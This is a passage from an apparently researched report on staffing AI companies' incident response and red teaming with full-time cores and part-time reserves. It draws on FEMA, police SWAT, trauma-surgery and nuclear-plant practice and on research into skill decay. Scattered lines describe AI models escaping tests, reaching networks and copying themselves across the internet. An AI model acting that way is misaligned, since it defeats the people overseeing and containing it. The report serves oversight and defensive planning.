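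When engineers from other teams go on call, somebody has to take over their regular work. If eight engineers each spend a quarter of their time on call, their teams lose the equivalent of two full-time employees. That is much cheaper than employing the ten or so people needed to keep two responders on duty around the clock. But if the company adds on-call duty without hiring anyone, its existing staff have more work.

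Reserving hours for response work keeps it from competing with a responder's regular job day to day. Google's engineers typically do no project work during an on-call shift. If no alerts arrive, they fix bugs to make the system healthier. Evernote, which makes a note-taking app, also explicitly frees its on-call engineers from project work. This protects people on the roster but not the off-duty specialists they call for help, so a company would need a separate agreement for them.

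Staff also need some reward for the extra work. Google gives time off or cash for being on call outside normal hours, capped at a share of salary so that nobody takes on too many shifts for the money. OpenAI's proposal on performance reviews would affect the managers who might otherwise refuse to release people, but might also tempt them to play down incidents. It would do less for a junior engineer who spends a week on an investigation and has no experiment to report, unless the company counted that week in the engineer's own review.

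Another of OpenAI's guidelines says the affected training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. This gives the manager of a part-time responder's main job a reason to cooperate, because keeping the responder busy with other work could delay the run.

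## The case for a full-time core with a trained reserve

The full-time core does the jobs that come up every week or in the first minutes of an incident. It triages alerts, sorting them by urgency and deciding which need a response. It also provides the incident commander, maintains the tools and runs the exercises.

A reserve adds people and specialist knowledge. During an incident, the engineer who wrote the training code can trace how a model reached the network, a biologist can judge whether its answers are dangerous, and other reservists can read logs overnight. In red teaming, the core would plan the tests and maintain the attack tools, and reservists would spend a week or two before a release attacking the model in their own subject. The core has to handle triage, because it must be done before anyone knows whether the reserve is needed.

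The US Army Corps of Engineers has a full-time core of about 15 staff for its public-works role in federal disaster response, according to *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*, a September 2025 report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Volunteers from the rest of the Corps form teams that each train for one kind of mission, such as removing debris or supplying emergency power. About a month after Hurricane Helene in 2024, the Corps had sent around 360 people. Officials said the teams sometimes lacked the expertise for unusual assignments, which have become more common. AI incidents vary at least as much, so an AI company should choose reservists with a wide range of specialities.

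### What to settle in advance

Selection of reservists should start from the skills the core lacks and include a test. West County SWAT, a regional police team in Orange County, California, puts candidates from its member departments through a strict performance review. Tactical officers must also pass fitness and firearms tests, according to the City of Fountain Valley's *West County SWAT*.

Reservists need working accounts and permission to read the relevant logs before an incident starts. A company may not want dozens of extra people to have permanent access to its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. It could instead prepare accounts that the core switches on when it calls someone in and switches off afterwards.

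Someone must also have clear authority to call the reserve. Under West County's rules, which the City of Cypress publishes, the officer in charge of an incident asks the SWAT commander to activate the team. If that officer isn't available, a dispatcher or any team member at the scene can ask instead, so one person's absence doesn't delay the request. An AI company could similarly let any on-call engineer request the reserve.

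It is easy to forget to plan for when reservists will return to their regular jobs. In August 2025 the Army Corps still had staff working on the recovery from the 2023 Maui wildfire. A research manager will lend people more readily if the agreement includes an end date and names the person who can extend it.

### A proposed AI reserve for the US government

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, which the Institute for Law & AI published in November 2025, covers national-security crises in which the US government would need AI specialists within days or weeks. Only some of the paper applies to companies. In one of its seven scenarios, a cyber-espionage agent escapes from a test and copies itself across the internet. That scenario seems less far-fetched since the Hugging Face attack.

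The Institute gives four reasons for not relying on permanent staff alone:

- Keeping hundreds of specialists at private-sector salaries would be too expensive, and federal pay ceilings would probably make it impossible.
- The people with the most current knowledge work on the newest models, and most of them are outside government.
- A government that calls in experts as needed can change the mix as threats change.
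- Permanent hiring is slow, while reservists can start quickly if the government has prepared them.

The second reason carries over best to companies. A full-time safety unit can fall behind the teams that train the models, even if they work in the same building. The need for a changing mix of skills also applies. Cost is a weaker argument at a company that can pay market salaries, though it would still pay for idle hours. Slow hiring is a problem only for reservists from outside the company, since internal ones are already on the payroll.

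Even the quicker federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months. One lets universities and nonprofits lend their staff to the government and share the cost, but it excludes for-profit companies, which employ most of the specialists. Another is open to company employees but bars them from work that an agency's regular staff already do. A third, for critical hiring needs, might bring people in within days or a couple of weeks, but it limits service to 60 days a year.

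Security clearance can take even longer. The Institute estimates that Secret clearance takes several months, and that Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes six months to more than a year. Non-citizens are not eligible, which rules out many AI researchers working in the United States.

Conflicts of interest are another problem. An expert who owns shares in an AI developer could profit from advising the government on an incident at that developer, and few people would sell their shares for a few weeks of public service.

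Companies have milder versions of both problems. They can finish background checks and access approvals before an incident. Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid, because a reservist may have to investigate a model that their own team is about to launch. The reservist should explain how the model works, but someone from another team should decide whether to launch it.

The Institute's most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. A permanent office would recruit experts from companies, universities and nonprofits, get them cleared in advance and run joint exercises, perhaps twice a year. Members would keep their ordinary jobs. During a crisis they would become Special Government Employees, a status for people whom an agency expects to serve no more than 130 days a year. Conflict-of-interest rules are somewhat looser for these employees. Members would have pay and job protection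 similar to those of military reservists.

Former officials told the Institute that civilian reserves are especially prone to poor coordination, because members come from different institutions and may not know who is in charge. The joint exercises are meant to prevent this. A company's reservists share an employer, but a biologist and a network engineer may still never have worked together.

The Institute also proposes "zero-hour" contracts, under which experts get clearance in advance, stay on retainer and bill only for the hours they work. Another option is a standing contract with several firms that compete for each task. This takes months to set up, and experts the Institute interviewed estimated that each order would then take weeks, or up to two months. That might be fine for a long investigation but is far too slow for containment. A company that signs a retainer should therefore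 check how soon the firm promises to start.

The Institute based its proposals on interviews and legal research, not on a trial run. It mentions one existing reserve, FEMA's Surge Capacity Force, as a possible model, and auditors have examined how that force performed.

### FEMA's Surge Capacity Force

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) leads the US government's response to disasters. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress authorised a reserve of federal employees who could join it in a catastrophe. *FEMA Needs to Effectively Designate Volunteers and Manage the Surge Capacity Force* (2020), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), FEMA's parent department, explains how the reserve works. FEMA first sends its own reservists and on-call staff, then volunteers from the rest of DHS, then volunteers from other agencies. Volunteers should be able to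 deploy within 48 hours of activation and serve for up to 45 days. Their home agencies continue to pay them, and FEMA reimburses overtime and travel.

The department first activated the volunteers in 2012, when more than 1,100 helped after Hurricane Sandy. In 2017, after three hurricanes and the California wildfires, FEMA took on 4,063. Of these, 2,740 came from within the department and 1,323 from 34 other federal agencies.

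FEMA had identified qualified volunteers inside the department and required quarterly updates to their roster. It had no roster for the other agencies, no clear commitment from them, and no contacts there until after the activation. Many officials at those agencies had never heard of the force. Late recruiting delayed everything that followed, so FEMA waived the training that volunteers were supposed to complete before they left. The auditors called the operation disorderly and inefficient.

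The audit is good evidence that a reserve needs a roster and firm commitments from the people who lend staff. It is much weaker evidence of how well the volunteers worked, because FEMA judged success only by whether it supplied the number of people requested. An AI company should also record how long its reservists took to start useful work and how much help they needed.

FEMA activated about 1,290 volunteers for Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, according to GAO. For the 2025 hurricane season, FEMA expected to have only 600, partly because the agencies that supply them had cut their own staff. A company's reserve could shrink in the same way after layoffs in research or engineering, even if the safety budget stayed the same.

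### A regional police team

A reserve can respond faster if it draws on a wide pool of people. North County SWAT, the part-time Orange County team that Fisher cites, has more than 80 members from five city police departments and the campus police at California State University, Fullerton. They include negotiators, dispatchers and medics as well as tactical officers, according to the City of Fullerton's *SWAT*. The City of Placentia notes that two doctors also volunteer.

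The North County SWAT team answers about 10 calls a year. In Behind the Badge's *North County SWAT trains to handle the most dangerous situations*, a lieutenant on the team explains that because its members come from several agencies, some are likely to be on duty in their ordinary jobs when a call comes. They carry their equipment in their vehicles and can start before the others arrive. The lieutenant gives no measured response times, but the logic is sound. An AI company with reservists in both San Francisco and London would be more likely to have some of them awake when an incident starts.

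North County SWAT trains for 160 hours a year, or about four working weeks. If 80 members each trained for the full 160 hours, the total would be 12,800 hours, roughly the working time of seven full-time employees (at 1,760 hours each). The cities get 80 trained people for those hours, but only when they call them out. A company with 20 reservists on this schedule would give up 3,200 hours a year, or just under two full-time posts.

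The team's police officers all have other duties, so it isn't a full core-and-reserve arrangement. Fisher suggests that departments could at least add full-time operators to mostly part-time teams. A few full-time members could plan the training and look after the equipment, as the core would at an AI company.

### Outside experts as a second reserve

Companies can also call on people they don't employ. OpenAI set up a Red Teaming Network of outside experts in 2023 and said that members might contribute as few as five to ten hours a year. It chooses members to suit each project, so many may not test a particular model. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o, more than 100 outside testers worked on successive versions of the model between early March and late June 2024.

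Someone who works five hours a year can contribute knowledge of a language or profession that the company's staff lack, but can't learn the company's internal tools well enough to help contain an incident. A network like this is therefore a reserve for red teaming only.

Evaluation organisations offer deeper expertise. Staff at the nonprofit METR, for example, regularly develop standard tests of whether AI systems pose serious risks. But an evaluator that helps a company repair a model may later have to judge whether the repair worked, so the company should use different people for the two jobs.

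A company can keep a security firm on retainer for incident response, and OpenAI used outside firms in July 2026. The contract should specify which logs the firm's staff may read, whether they may handle model weights and who can approve more access. Setting up accounts and equipment for new government staff normally takes a few weeks, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A company that waited until an incident to do this setup could lose days, even if it worked much faster than the government.

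Outside responders also need supervision. US agencies that use contractors for critical work must have employees who can evaluate that work and suggest alternatives, and an official must give final approval where necessary. An AI company would be wise to adopt the same rule. A security firm may recommend shutting down a cluster of machines, but a member of the core should understand the reasons and make the decision.

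### When the reserve doesn't come

Employers may refuse to release reservists in a crisis because they need them most then. Under the federal scheme for borrowing staff from universities and nonprofits, the lender can end the arrangement at any time. One academic told the Institute that colleagues sometimes struggle to get leave for government service even in ordinary times and with plenty of notice.

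The US Environmental Protection Agency has no employees who work only on natural disasters, so it sends some of the 210 to 260 coordinators who normally handle oil and chemical spills. Officials told GAO that this creates backlogs in the coordinators' main work. After the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires, the agency met a 30-day deadline to clear hazardous materials from homes, a job that would normally take two to four months, but officials reported burnout among the staff.

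A company can reduce the conflict by limiting how many reservists it takes from any one team. It has less control over outside firms. If the same flaw affected several AI developers at once, they might all call the same few specialists, so a retainer should state which client the firm will help first.

Some rosters overstate how qualified their members are. GAO held focus groups with more than 100 FEMA incident staff about the 2017 and 2018 disaster seasons. According to the homeland-security news site HSToday, participants said that FEMA's system listed some colleagues as qualified when they lacked the skills for their positions. One participant described supervising "qualified" staff who didn't know the eligibility rules for people applying for help.

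People with the right skills may also be busy elsewhere. On 1 November 2024, after Hurricanes Helene and Milton, FEMA had 2,585 people in the group that helps survivors apply for assistance, and only nine were available. The best check is an unannounced drill in which the core calls everyone on the list and counts how many can log in and complete a basic task within an hour.

### When the core is too small

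Reservists add to the core's capacity but also take up its time. After Hurricane Helene, FEMA sent employees who were not fully trained, including grant managers who don't normally work on disasters. Less experienced staff often had to pass survivors' applications to experienced colleagues, adding to their work and slowing the process. By December 2024 FEMA had a backlog of about 500,000 applications, though a general staff shortage also contributed.

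Cuts to the core weaken the reserve too, because the core trains it. More than 4,300 employees left FEMA in the 2025 fiscal year, and GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) found that the agency had not based its staff reductions on an analysis of the workforce it needed. The losses included training staff, and FEMA officials had warned in 2025 that the agency might not be able to train as many people. An AI company that used its new reserve as a reason to shrink its full-time unit could run into the same problem.

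American emergency managers commonly aim for about one supervisor for every five responders. A core of six people working in three shifts has two on duty at a time, who could direct about ten reservists. If the company called in 40, most would be waiting for instructions or acting without them, unless some had already trained to lead teams.

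## Whether part-time duty costs skill and depth

Part-time responders and red teamers usually train for fewer hours than full-time ones, handle fewer real cases and go longer between uses of a skill. Each of these could make them worse at the work, but a company can change all three without making anyone full-time.

Showing that part-timers do worse is therefore not enough to identify the cause. If the cause is too little training, part-timers should catch up once they train for as many hours as full-timers, and their other job must be what limits their training hours. If the cause is too few cases, people who have handled more should perform better, even after researchers account for managers sending their best people to the most incidents. If skills fade between uses, the same people should score worse when retested after a gap, and part-timers should have longer gaps than full-timers.

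### Training hours in police tactical teams

*Where is SWAT Heading?* (O'Brien, 2008) reports that the National Tactical Officers Association then recommended at least two days of training a month for part-time teams and at least 25 per cent of duty time for full-time ones. Assuming eight-hour days, the part-time minimum is 192 hours a year (2 × 8 × 12). The minimum for a full-time officer on a 40-hour week is 520 hours (a quarter of 2,080, before subtracting leave), or 2.7 times as much.

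These figures may be out of date. Police1 reports that the NTOA first issued its SWAT standard in 2008 and updated it in 2011 and 2015, and Police and Security News' *NTOA Releases new Public Order and Tactical Response Operations Standards* (2024) announced another version. The figures still give a rough idea of how large a difference in training the profession was prepared to accept.

O'Brien acknowledges that many teams found even the minimum hard to meet. North County SWAT trains 160 hours a year, which would fall short of it. *Training New Tactical Response Team Officers* describes a 14-member part-time team in Nampa, Idaho, whose manual required four hours a month on top of other monthly training.

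Pressure from the main job could plausibly keep part-time staff from training. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Special Teams Training and Deployments* requires unit commanders to let staff with collateral duties, such as crisis negotiators, attend required training. The rule probably exists because some commanders are reluctant to release people.

The most detailed data on how teams train come from Klinger and Rojek (2008), in *A Multi-Method Study of Special Weapons and Tactics Teams*, which the US Department of Justice funded. They surveyed police agencies with at least 50 officers, asked teams for standardised incident reports, visited several departments, and accompanied local teams to training and real operations. Of the 2,027 agencies they telephoned, 1,183 had a tactical team, but fewer than a third of those answered the survey. Fewer than one agency in ten sent any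 incident reports, and seven agencies sent more than half of the 476 reports.

In the survey, 88 per cent of teams consisted entirely of part-time officers, 8 per cent were entirely full-time and 4 per cent were mixed. Nikolow's *National SWAT Study Reveals Insights about Agencies Across the U.S* summarises a later national survey of 254 agencies, which also found that about 90 per cent of teams were part-time.

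In Klinger and Rojek's survey, officers on 81 per cent of the teams trained 8 to 20 hours a month, or 96 to 240 hours a year. Eight teams did no training in a typical month, while about 6 per cent trained for 40 hours or more. Officers on part-time teams tended to train far less than those on full-time or mixed teams.

The study doesn't show whether this affected results. Klinger and Rojek say they could not determine whether any way of organising a team was better than another, because they had no sound standard for judging performance. Shootings were the obvious measure, but they were too rare to use. The researchers estimated that officers had deliberately fired at suspects 342 times in tens of thousands of operations. They also estimated 39 accidental shots, which they blamed on poor training, but that figure covers all teams together, so it doesn't show whether part-timers fired more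 than their share.

Comparing teams by staffing type would have been difficult even with a good measure of performance. Only about 30 teams, 8 per cent of the sample, were full-time, and most of those belonged to large departments in big cities. They would have faced different kinds of calls than a part-time team in a small town, and probably had more money for equipment.

Klinger and Rojek still advise the teams that train least to train more. The teams they accompanied did in the field what they had practised, and realistic exercises exposed weaknesses that the teams could correct. This is a reasonable argument for training but a much weaker one for full-time staffing, since a department could also give its part-timers another day of training a month.

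### Real cases

A larger roster spreads the same incidents over more people. Suppose an AI company has six serious incidents a year and each needs three responders, for a total of 18 assignments. Six full-time responders would average three incidents each per year, while 24 part-timers would average 0.75.

But hiring full-time staff doesn't create more incidents. The average team in the police survey served about 14 warrants a year and dealt with three or four barricaded suspects, but had a hostage incident only once every two years. Its officers had to learn hostage rescue almost entirely through training, whether or not they were full-time. An AI company's full-time responders may get plenty of practice at sorting alerts but almost none at containing a model that has escaped from a test.

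Even one real case may help part-time responders keep their skills. In *Preservation of Basic Life Support Competencies Among Certified First Responders*, Goričan, Šorgo and Strnad (2026) tested Slovenian volunteers, mostly firefighters, whom dispatchers send to cardiac arrests. The volunteers take a 10-hour course and then a refresher of at least five hours every year. Examiners scored their practical skills out of 55.

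Newly certified volunteers had a median score of 54. Volunteers with five to ten years' experience who had attended no cardiac arrest since their last certification scored 49, a statistically significant difference. Experienced volunteers who had attended at least one scored 52, which was not significantly lower than the newcomers' score. Both experienced groups retained their knowledge of theory. The number of cases made no significant difference to volunteers in their first year, perhaps because their training was still fresh.

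The weakness of this comparison is that volunteers were not assigned to cases at random, so those who attended one may have been keener or more capable from the start. Goričan and colleagues had no earlier scores for the experienced group, so they could not check this. They also measured test performance, not patient survival.

Research on hospitals has a similar selection problem. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, cites evidence that medical facilities tend to provide better care when they perform a procedure often. Practice could explain this, but a hospital with good results may also attract more patients and better surgeons. *EIT 2025 Supplementary Table S1* (2025), a list of research gaps from the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, reports limited evidence on how many cardiac arrests ambulance crews need to attend.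 It calls for studies that deliberately increase crews' exposure, which would avoid much of this problem.

AI companies could study this with their own incident records. If managers choose responders for each incident, they will probably choose the best ones, who then accumulate the most cases, so the records will make experience look more useful than it is. An on-call rotation assigns each incident to whoever is on duty, which is closer to chance. Serious incidents are too few for a comparison, but the largest developers have enough minor ones to see whether people who have handled more cases find causes faster.

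Incident responders have much more trouble than red teams finding real cases to practise on. A red-team tester can attack a model whenever there is time and access, so a part-time tester is mainly short of hours.

### Skill loss between uses

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined earlier studies that tested people at the end of training and again after a period without practice. Their main analysis covers 178 results and 8,719 people. They measured the loss as an effect size, *d*, which is the average score after the gap minus the average score at the end of training, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores). A *d* of −1 means the average score fell by one standard deviation.

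| Time without practice | Results | People | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 45 | about 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 3,325 | −1.03 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 680 | −1.54 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 766 | −0.95 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 2,656 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 302 | −1.42 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 670 | −1.04 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | 275 | −1.28 |

The paper's abstract gives a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year, but the detailed figures give 1.28, based on only three results. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.28 would put the average person below about 90 per cent of people who have just finished training.

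The losses in the table don't grow steadily with time, probably because each row draws on different studies with different tasks. Half the results concern gaps of one to seven days, and 88 per cent of the data come from laboratories. The table is good evidence that unused skills fade, but it doesn't reliably show how much an experienced engineer forgets in six months.

Arthur and colleagues also found that skill loss was larger for mental tasks (−1.15) than for physical ones (−0.75), and larger when the test measured accuracy (−1.00) than when it measured speed (−0.32). Both differences are unfavorable for incident responders at AI companies, whose work is almost entirely mental and depends on accurate diagnosis.

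Performance fell by 0.94 standard deviations when people took the second test in the same setting as the first, and by 2.07 when the setting was different. The 2.07 figure comes from only four results, but the difference supports holding drills with the tools and accounts responders would use in a real incident.

It is less clear whether responders would forget a fixed procedure, such as the steps for shutting down a run, sooner than how to investigate. Arthur and colleagues expected fixed sequences to fade faster and found the opposite. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, found that they do fade faster. Both meta-analyses found that mentally demanding tasks fade more. A company can at least write down a shutdown procedure, so that nobody has to remember it under pressure.

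A much larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It estimates that accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lost half their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. At those rates, a responder who practised every three months would lose about 0.24 standard deviations of accuracy between sessions (3 × 0.08), and one who practised once a year would lose 0.96.

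These estimates cover only skills with a physical component. Tatel's dissertation, which also draws on 457 sources, excludes tasks in which people only speak or recognise a correct answer. Working out from a log why a model ignored an instruction is a different kind of skill, and the 1998 results suggest it might fade faster.

Resuscitation is a useful comparison because hospital staff learn it as one small part of a larger job. In *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Competency Retention Among Registered Nurses*, AL-Helih, Al-Ruzzieh and colleagues (2026) followed 265 nurses at a cancer hospital in Jordan. All passed a practical test straight after training. The researchers then retested each nurse once, after one, three or six months.

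Among nurses on general wards, 74 per cent failed the test and needed more training after one month, and 91 per cent did after six months. In critical care, 83 per cent did both times. Critical-care nurses probably see more cardiac arrests, but the researchers didn't record how many each nurse had attended, and the two groups also differed in age and experience.

The Slovenian volunteers did far better. The 97 newcomers whom Goričan and colleagues retested after a year had the same median score, 53, as at the start. Some of this difference probably comes from the marking, since a nurse who missed a single requirement failed the whole test, while a volunteer lost a few points for the same mistake. The volunteers who returned may also have been the more committed ones, since only 97 of the 342 who took the first test were retested.

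Other reviews also disagree about how fast these skills fade. *Skill retention after school-based CPR training* found that children kept their skills for at least two to four months, and that later declines were not statistically significant. *Effectiveness and sustainability of neonatal resuscitation training programs*, which covers health workers in poorer countries, reports substantial skill loss in five studies without refresher training or other continuing support.

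The timing of practice may matter more than the total hours. Lee (2026), in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, reviewed 20 studies and found that people generally retained more when trainers spread practice over several sessions. In one randomised trial with a low risk of bias, nursing students who had spaced sessions were better at compressing the chest to the right depth three months later. The studies varied too much for Lee to calculate an overall effect, and several had weaknesses in their design.

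Refreshers can also be short. In the German study *Emergency training in medical practices and resuscitation quality*, staff at doctors' practices performed poorly at first, although most had trained within the previous three years. A session of about three hours improved many of their skills significantly.

For an AI company, these findings favour a short drill every month or two over an annual training week. They also mean that working full-time does little by itself to preserve skill. The nurses in Jordan worked with patients, yet most could not pass a resuscitation test a month after training. A full-time safety engineer who never practises containment could be as out of practice as a researcher on the reserve list.

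### Expertise in AI red teaming

No published study appears to have compared how many faults experienced and occasional testers find in the same AI model. Claims about expertise in this field therefore rest on practitioners' accounts and on arguments about what the work requires.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that companies focus too narrowly on flaws in the model itself. They think a red team should also question why the company is building a system, how people will use it and how it will interact with other software. They want this questioning to begin before anyone writes code and continue until the company retires the system.

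Such a broad job requires several kinds of expertise. Majumdar and colleagues consider technical staff best suited to investigating a model's weaknesses, while policy experts can spot conflicts with regulation and subject specialists can judge the likely real-world effects. They cite earlier research that found most employees who do red teaming have limited knowledge of languages, culture, history, law or ethics. Most testing is also in English only. A tester with years of experience attacking models may still not know whether an answer in Swahili is offensive or a legal argument is sound.

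Full-time teams also have gaps in expertise, since a permanent team's biologist and linguist cover only their own fields. Part-time specialists can fill many of these gaps if someone on the team can turn their knowledge into a test.

Red teamers' methods also go out of date, which is mostly not a problem in resuscitation, where a nurse who remembers last year's training perfectly will still do most things right. Even a red teamer who has forgotten nothing may find that last year's attacks no longer work, as Microsoft's team did when GPT-4 arrived. That is one anecdote about one large jump between models, and nobody appears to have measured how long a typical testing method stays useful.

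Occasional testers are probably more exposed to this than full-time ones. Someone who joins a red team for one week every six months may have to learn a new model, new tools and new safeguards before starting any useful testing. A company can narrow the gap by giving them up-to-date automated tools, like the one Anthropic tested against its bug bounties. Part-timers could then spend their week deciding what to test and whether the results are dangerous.

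Majumdar and colleagues note that exposure to harmful content can cause red teamers psychological harm and make them less productive. Taking turns would limit each person's exposure, so a company may not want anyone to do some kinds of testing full-time.

### When current knowledge makes up for less practice

Part-timers spend fewer hours on drills, but the breadth and up-to-date knowledge they bring from their main jobs can make up for this when those jobs use the same skill. An engineer who reads training logs every day doesn't lose that skill between incidents, and a virologist doesn't need red-team practice to recognise a workable laboratory method.

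The same is true of tracing a fault through code that the responder wrote, testing a model in the responder's native language, and reviewing a plan for legal problems. It is also true of much of the early questioning that Majumdar and colleagues recommend. They expect managers, lawyers and risk staff to take part, and a lawyer can challenge the assumptions behind a product without knowing how to attack a model.

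Such knowledge helps much less with tasks that nobody performs in an ordinary research or engineering job, such as commanding an incident, preserving evidence while colleagues shut systems down, or combining several weaknesses into a long attack. A company should either leave this work to full-time staff or make sure that part-timers practise it regularly.

Some tasks fall in between. Dartmouth College's *Improving Cybersecurity Incident Response Team (CSIRT) Skills, Dynamics and Effectiveness* (2017) emphasises the decision about when to bring in other people. Calling for help with a routine incident wastes colleagues' time, while waiting too long with an unusual one can increase the harm. An engineer's knowledge of the system helps with this decision, but so does experience of many false alarms, which full-time responders are more likely to have.

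The Dartmouth researchers and their partners held 52 focus groups with about 150 people from response teams in five countries. They still concluded that good performance among computer-security responders "is not well understood". They advise measuring what teams can do at their best, in regular exercises and simulations, as well as their everyday work.

An AI company could use such exercises to compare its own full-time and part-time staff. It could plant known faults in a test system, give both groups the same number of hours and count what each finds. For responders, it could replay an old incident that neither group has seen and record how long each takes to find the cause. It could then give the part-timers extra training and repeat the exercise with new faults to see whether the training closes any gap.

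## Whether part-time duty slows the response

A part-time responder has to drop other work or get out of bed before starting on an incident. That delay is only one of several between a model doing something harmful and somebody stopping it.

### Where the time goes

Response time is the sum of six intervals, though some of them can overlap.

| Step | It ends when | What mainly shortens it |
|---|---|---|
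| Detection | A monitor or a person notices something wrong | Monitoring that covers the activity; people with time to read logs |
| Alert | The warning reaches a responder | Paging software and an up-to-date roster |
| Arrival | The responder is logged in with the right access | Staff on shift; accounts set up beforehand |
| Understanding | Responders know what the model is doing | Knowledge of the system; good logs |
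| Decision | Someone orders a stop or rules one out | Clear rules; practice |
| Containment | The harmful activity stops | Technical controls that work at once |

Arrival time depends more on the roster than on whether the responders have another job. A full-time unit with people on shift can cut arrival time to almost nothing, but not if its members only take turns on call at night.

A responder who starts sooner can still finish later, as some invented figures show. Suppose the alert takes 5 minutes, understanding the problem 60, the decision 20 and containment 5. A responder on shift who starts within 2 minutes finishes in 92 minutes, while an on-call engineer who needs 20 minutes to log in finishes in 110. But if the responder on shift doesn't know the system and needs 90 minutes to understand the problem, their total rises to 122 minutes, which is 12 more than the on-call engineer's.

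If software automatically pauses a suspicious run before anyone arrives, a slow responder leaves the run idle for longer. The delay is expensive if the alarm was false, but the model can't do further harm while it is paused.

### Assembling a police team in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) started its SWAT unit in the late 1960s with 60 part-time officers, in fifteen teams of four, who trained together once a month. In 1971 it made them full-time. The department's own history, *Special Weapons and Tactics*, gives three reasons: the activities of "subversive groups", rising crime, and "the continuing difficulty of mustering a team response in a timely manner".

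Slow assembly was thus a persistent problem, and it helped prompt the department to reorganise the unit. But the other two reasons concern the amount of work, which would have favoured a full-time team even if the part-timers had arrived promptly. The LAPD gives no response times from before or after the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The part-time team could do difficult work once it was in place. Its first mission was a four-hour siege that ended when members of the Black Panther Party surrendered to its officers.

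Police officers have to gather at one address with weapons and armour, whereas most AI responders need only a laptop and an internet connection. The Los Angeles experience applies more directly to work that people can't do remotely, such as cutting power in a data centre. It would also apply to a company that let staff reach its most sensitive systems only from the office. Such a company would have to allow for travel time and might need someone in the building at night.

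### Trauma surgeons in the hospital and at home

Hospitals face a similar choice between keeping a trauma surgeon in the building overnight and having one on call from home. Prompt involvement of a surgeon is standard care for badly injured patients. *The effect of an on-site trauma surgeon during resuscitations* (van Maarseveen, Ham and Leenen, 2022) notes that doctors still disagree about how much it helps to have the surgeon on site.

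*Outcome of severely injured patients in a unique trauma system* (van Wessem, Leenen and colleagues, 2023) reports that having senior trauma surgeons in the hospital has made treatment more efficient. It describes the research on whether fewer patients die as equivocal.

There are plausible reasons why a surgeon's faster arrival might not save many lives. Emergency doctors and nurses start treatment before the surgeon gets there, and some patients don't need an operation in the first half-hour. Others have injuries that no surgeon could repair. Similarly, if a junior responder at an AI company can cut a model's network access straight away, it matters less if the specialist takes another 20 minutes to log in.

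These studies compare surgeons by where they are, not by whether they work full-time or part-time. They suggest that a company worried about slow arrival should first look at where its responders are and whether they are awake, because making them full-time without changing their hours would do little to speed their arrival.

The Utrecht hospital where van Wessem and colleagues work always has one trauma surgeon in the building and a second on call to help with urgent operations or several casualties at once. An AI company could copy this with one responder on shift and another on call at home, which would take about half as many shift staff as keeping two on shift.

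Even on-site staff can't respond to an emergency if nobody alerts them. Gerard (2025), in *Evaluating Surgical Response Times in Category 1 Major Trauma*, audited a major trauma centre in Stoke, England, because surgical teams don't always receive an alert when the hospital activates its most urgent trauma call. The audit identified only 37 patients, 30 of whom met the criteria for that call, which is too few to conclude much about deaths. It also considered whether a structured system of pager alerts would bring surgeons in earlier. Such a system is much cheaper than hiring more surgeons, and an AI company should check its own paging system before it pays for night shifts.

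### Competing duties at nuclear plants

A nuclear power plant always has workers on site, so the worry there is that they may be busy. The person who notifies the authorities in an emergency might also have to help shut down the reactor. If an accident requires both jobs at once, one of them will be delayed.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires plants to have enough people on shift at all times for the initial response to an accident, and to be able to bring in more people promptly. In 2011 it revised its emergency rules and added a requirement covering the other duties of on-shift staff (Federal Register, 2011). Under Appendix E to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations (10 CFR 50), a plant must analyse in detail the work of everyone on shift who has an emergency function, and show that they have no other responsibilities "that would prevent the timely performance of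 their assigned functions".

Under the NRC's staffing model, a plant can assign many emergency functions as additional duties if it shows that no credible accident would draw the person away from that work.

NEI (2011), guidance from the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, describes one way to do the analysis. The plant first lists the accidents it must consider, such as a fire that forces operators to abandon the control room and shut the reactor down from elsewhere. For each accident, analysts list every position on shift, what the emergency plan requires of it, and how many minutes pass before extra staff arrive. They also record any task not yet analysed and whether it needs a time-and-motion study, which measures how long the work takes. The NRC endorsed this method but lets plants use others.

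The analysis can lead to practical changes. Cooper Nuclear Station's *Cooper On-Shift Staffing Analysis Report*, which revises a December 2012 study, incorporates changes the plant made to reduce the burden on its shift workers. Plants also have to keep the analysis current. Arkansas Nuclear One (2025) told the NRC that a fourth revision had taken effect that March.

Extra staff also have deadlines for arriving. The NRC's 1980 guidance gave arrival times of 30 minutes for some and 60 for others. Its 2019 revision allows 60 and 90 minutes after the plant declares an alert, the second-lowest of four emergency levels. These times are a model, and each plant sets its own in its approved plan. They work only if the workers already on shift can manage alone until help comes, which is why the task analysis matters so much.

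An AI company could do a simple version of this analysis in a few days. It would pick several plausible incidents, including one during a product launch, and write down what each on-call person would have to do in each ten-minute period of the first hour. An infrastructure engineer might turn out to be responsible for both restoring a service and preserving the evidence of how a model broke into it. The company could then assign one of those tasks to someone else in advance, so that the engineer wouldn't have to choose between them during an incident.

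AI companies would find it harder to choose which accidents to analyze. Reactor designs change slowly and engineers have studied their failures for decades, while a new model may fail in ways nobody has listed. The plants' documents concern compliance, so they don't show how much faster a plant responds after doing the analysis. Still, the method directly addresses the main weakness of part-time duty, and a company can use it without years of incident records.

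### OpenAI's paging rule

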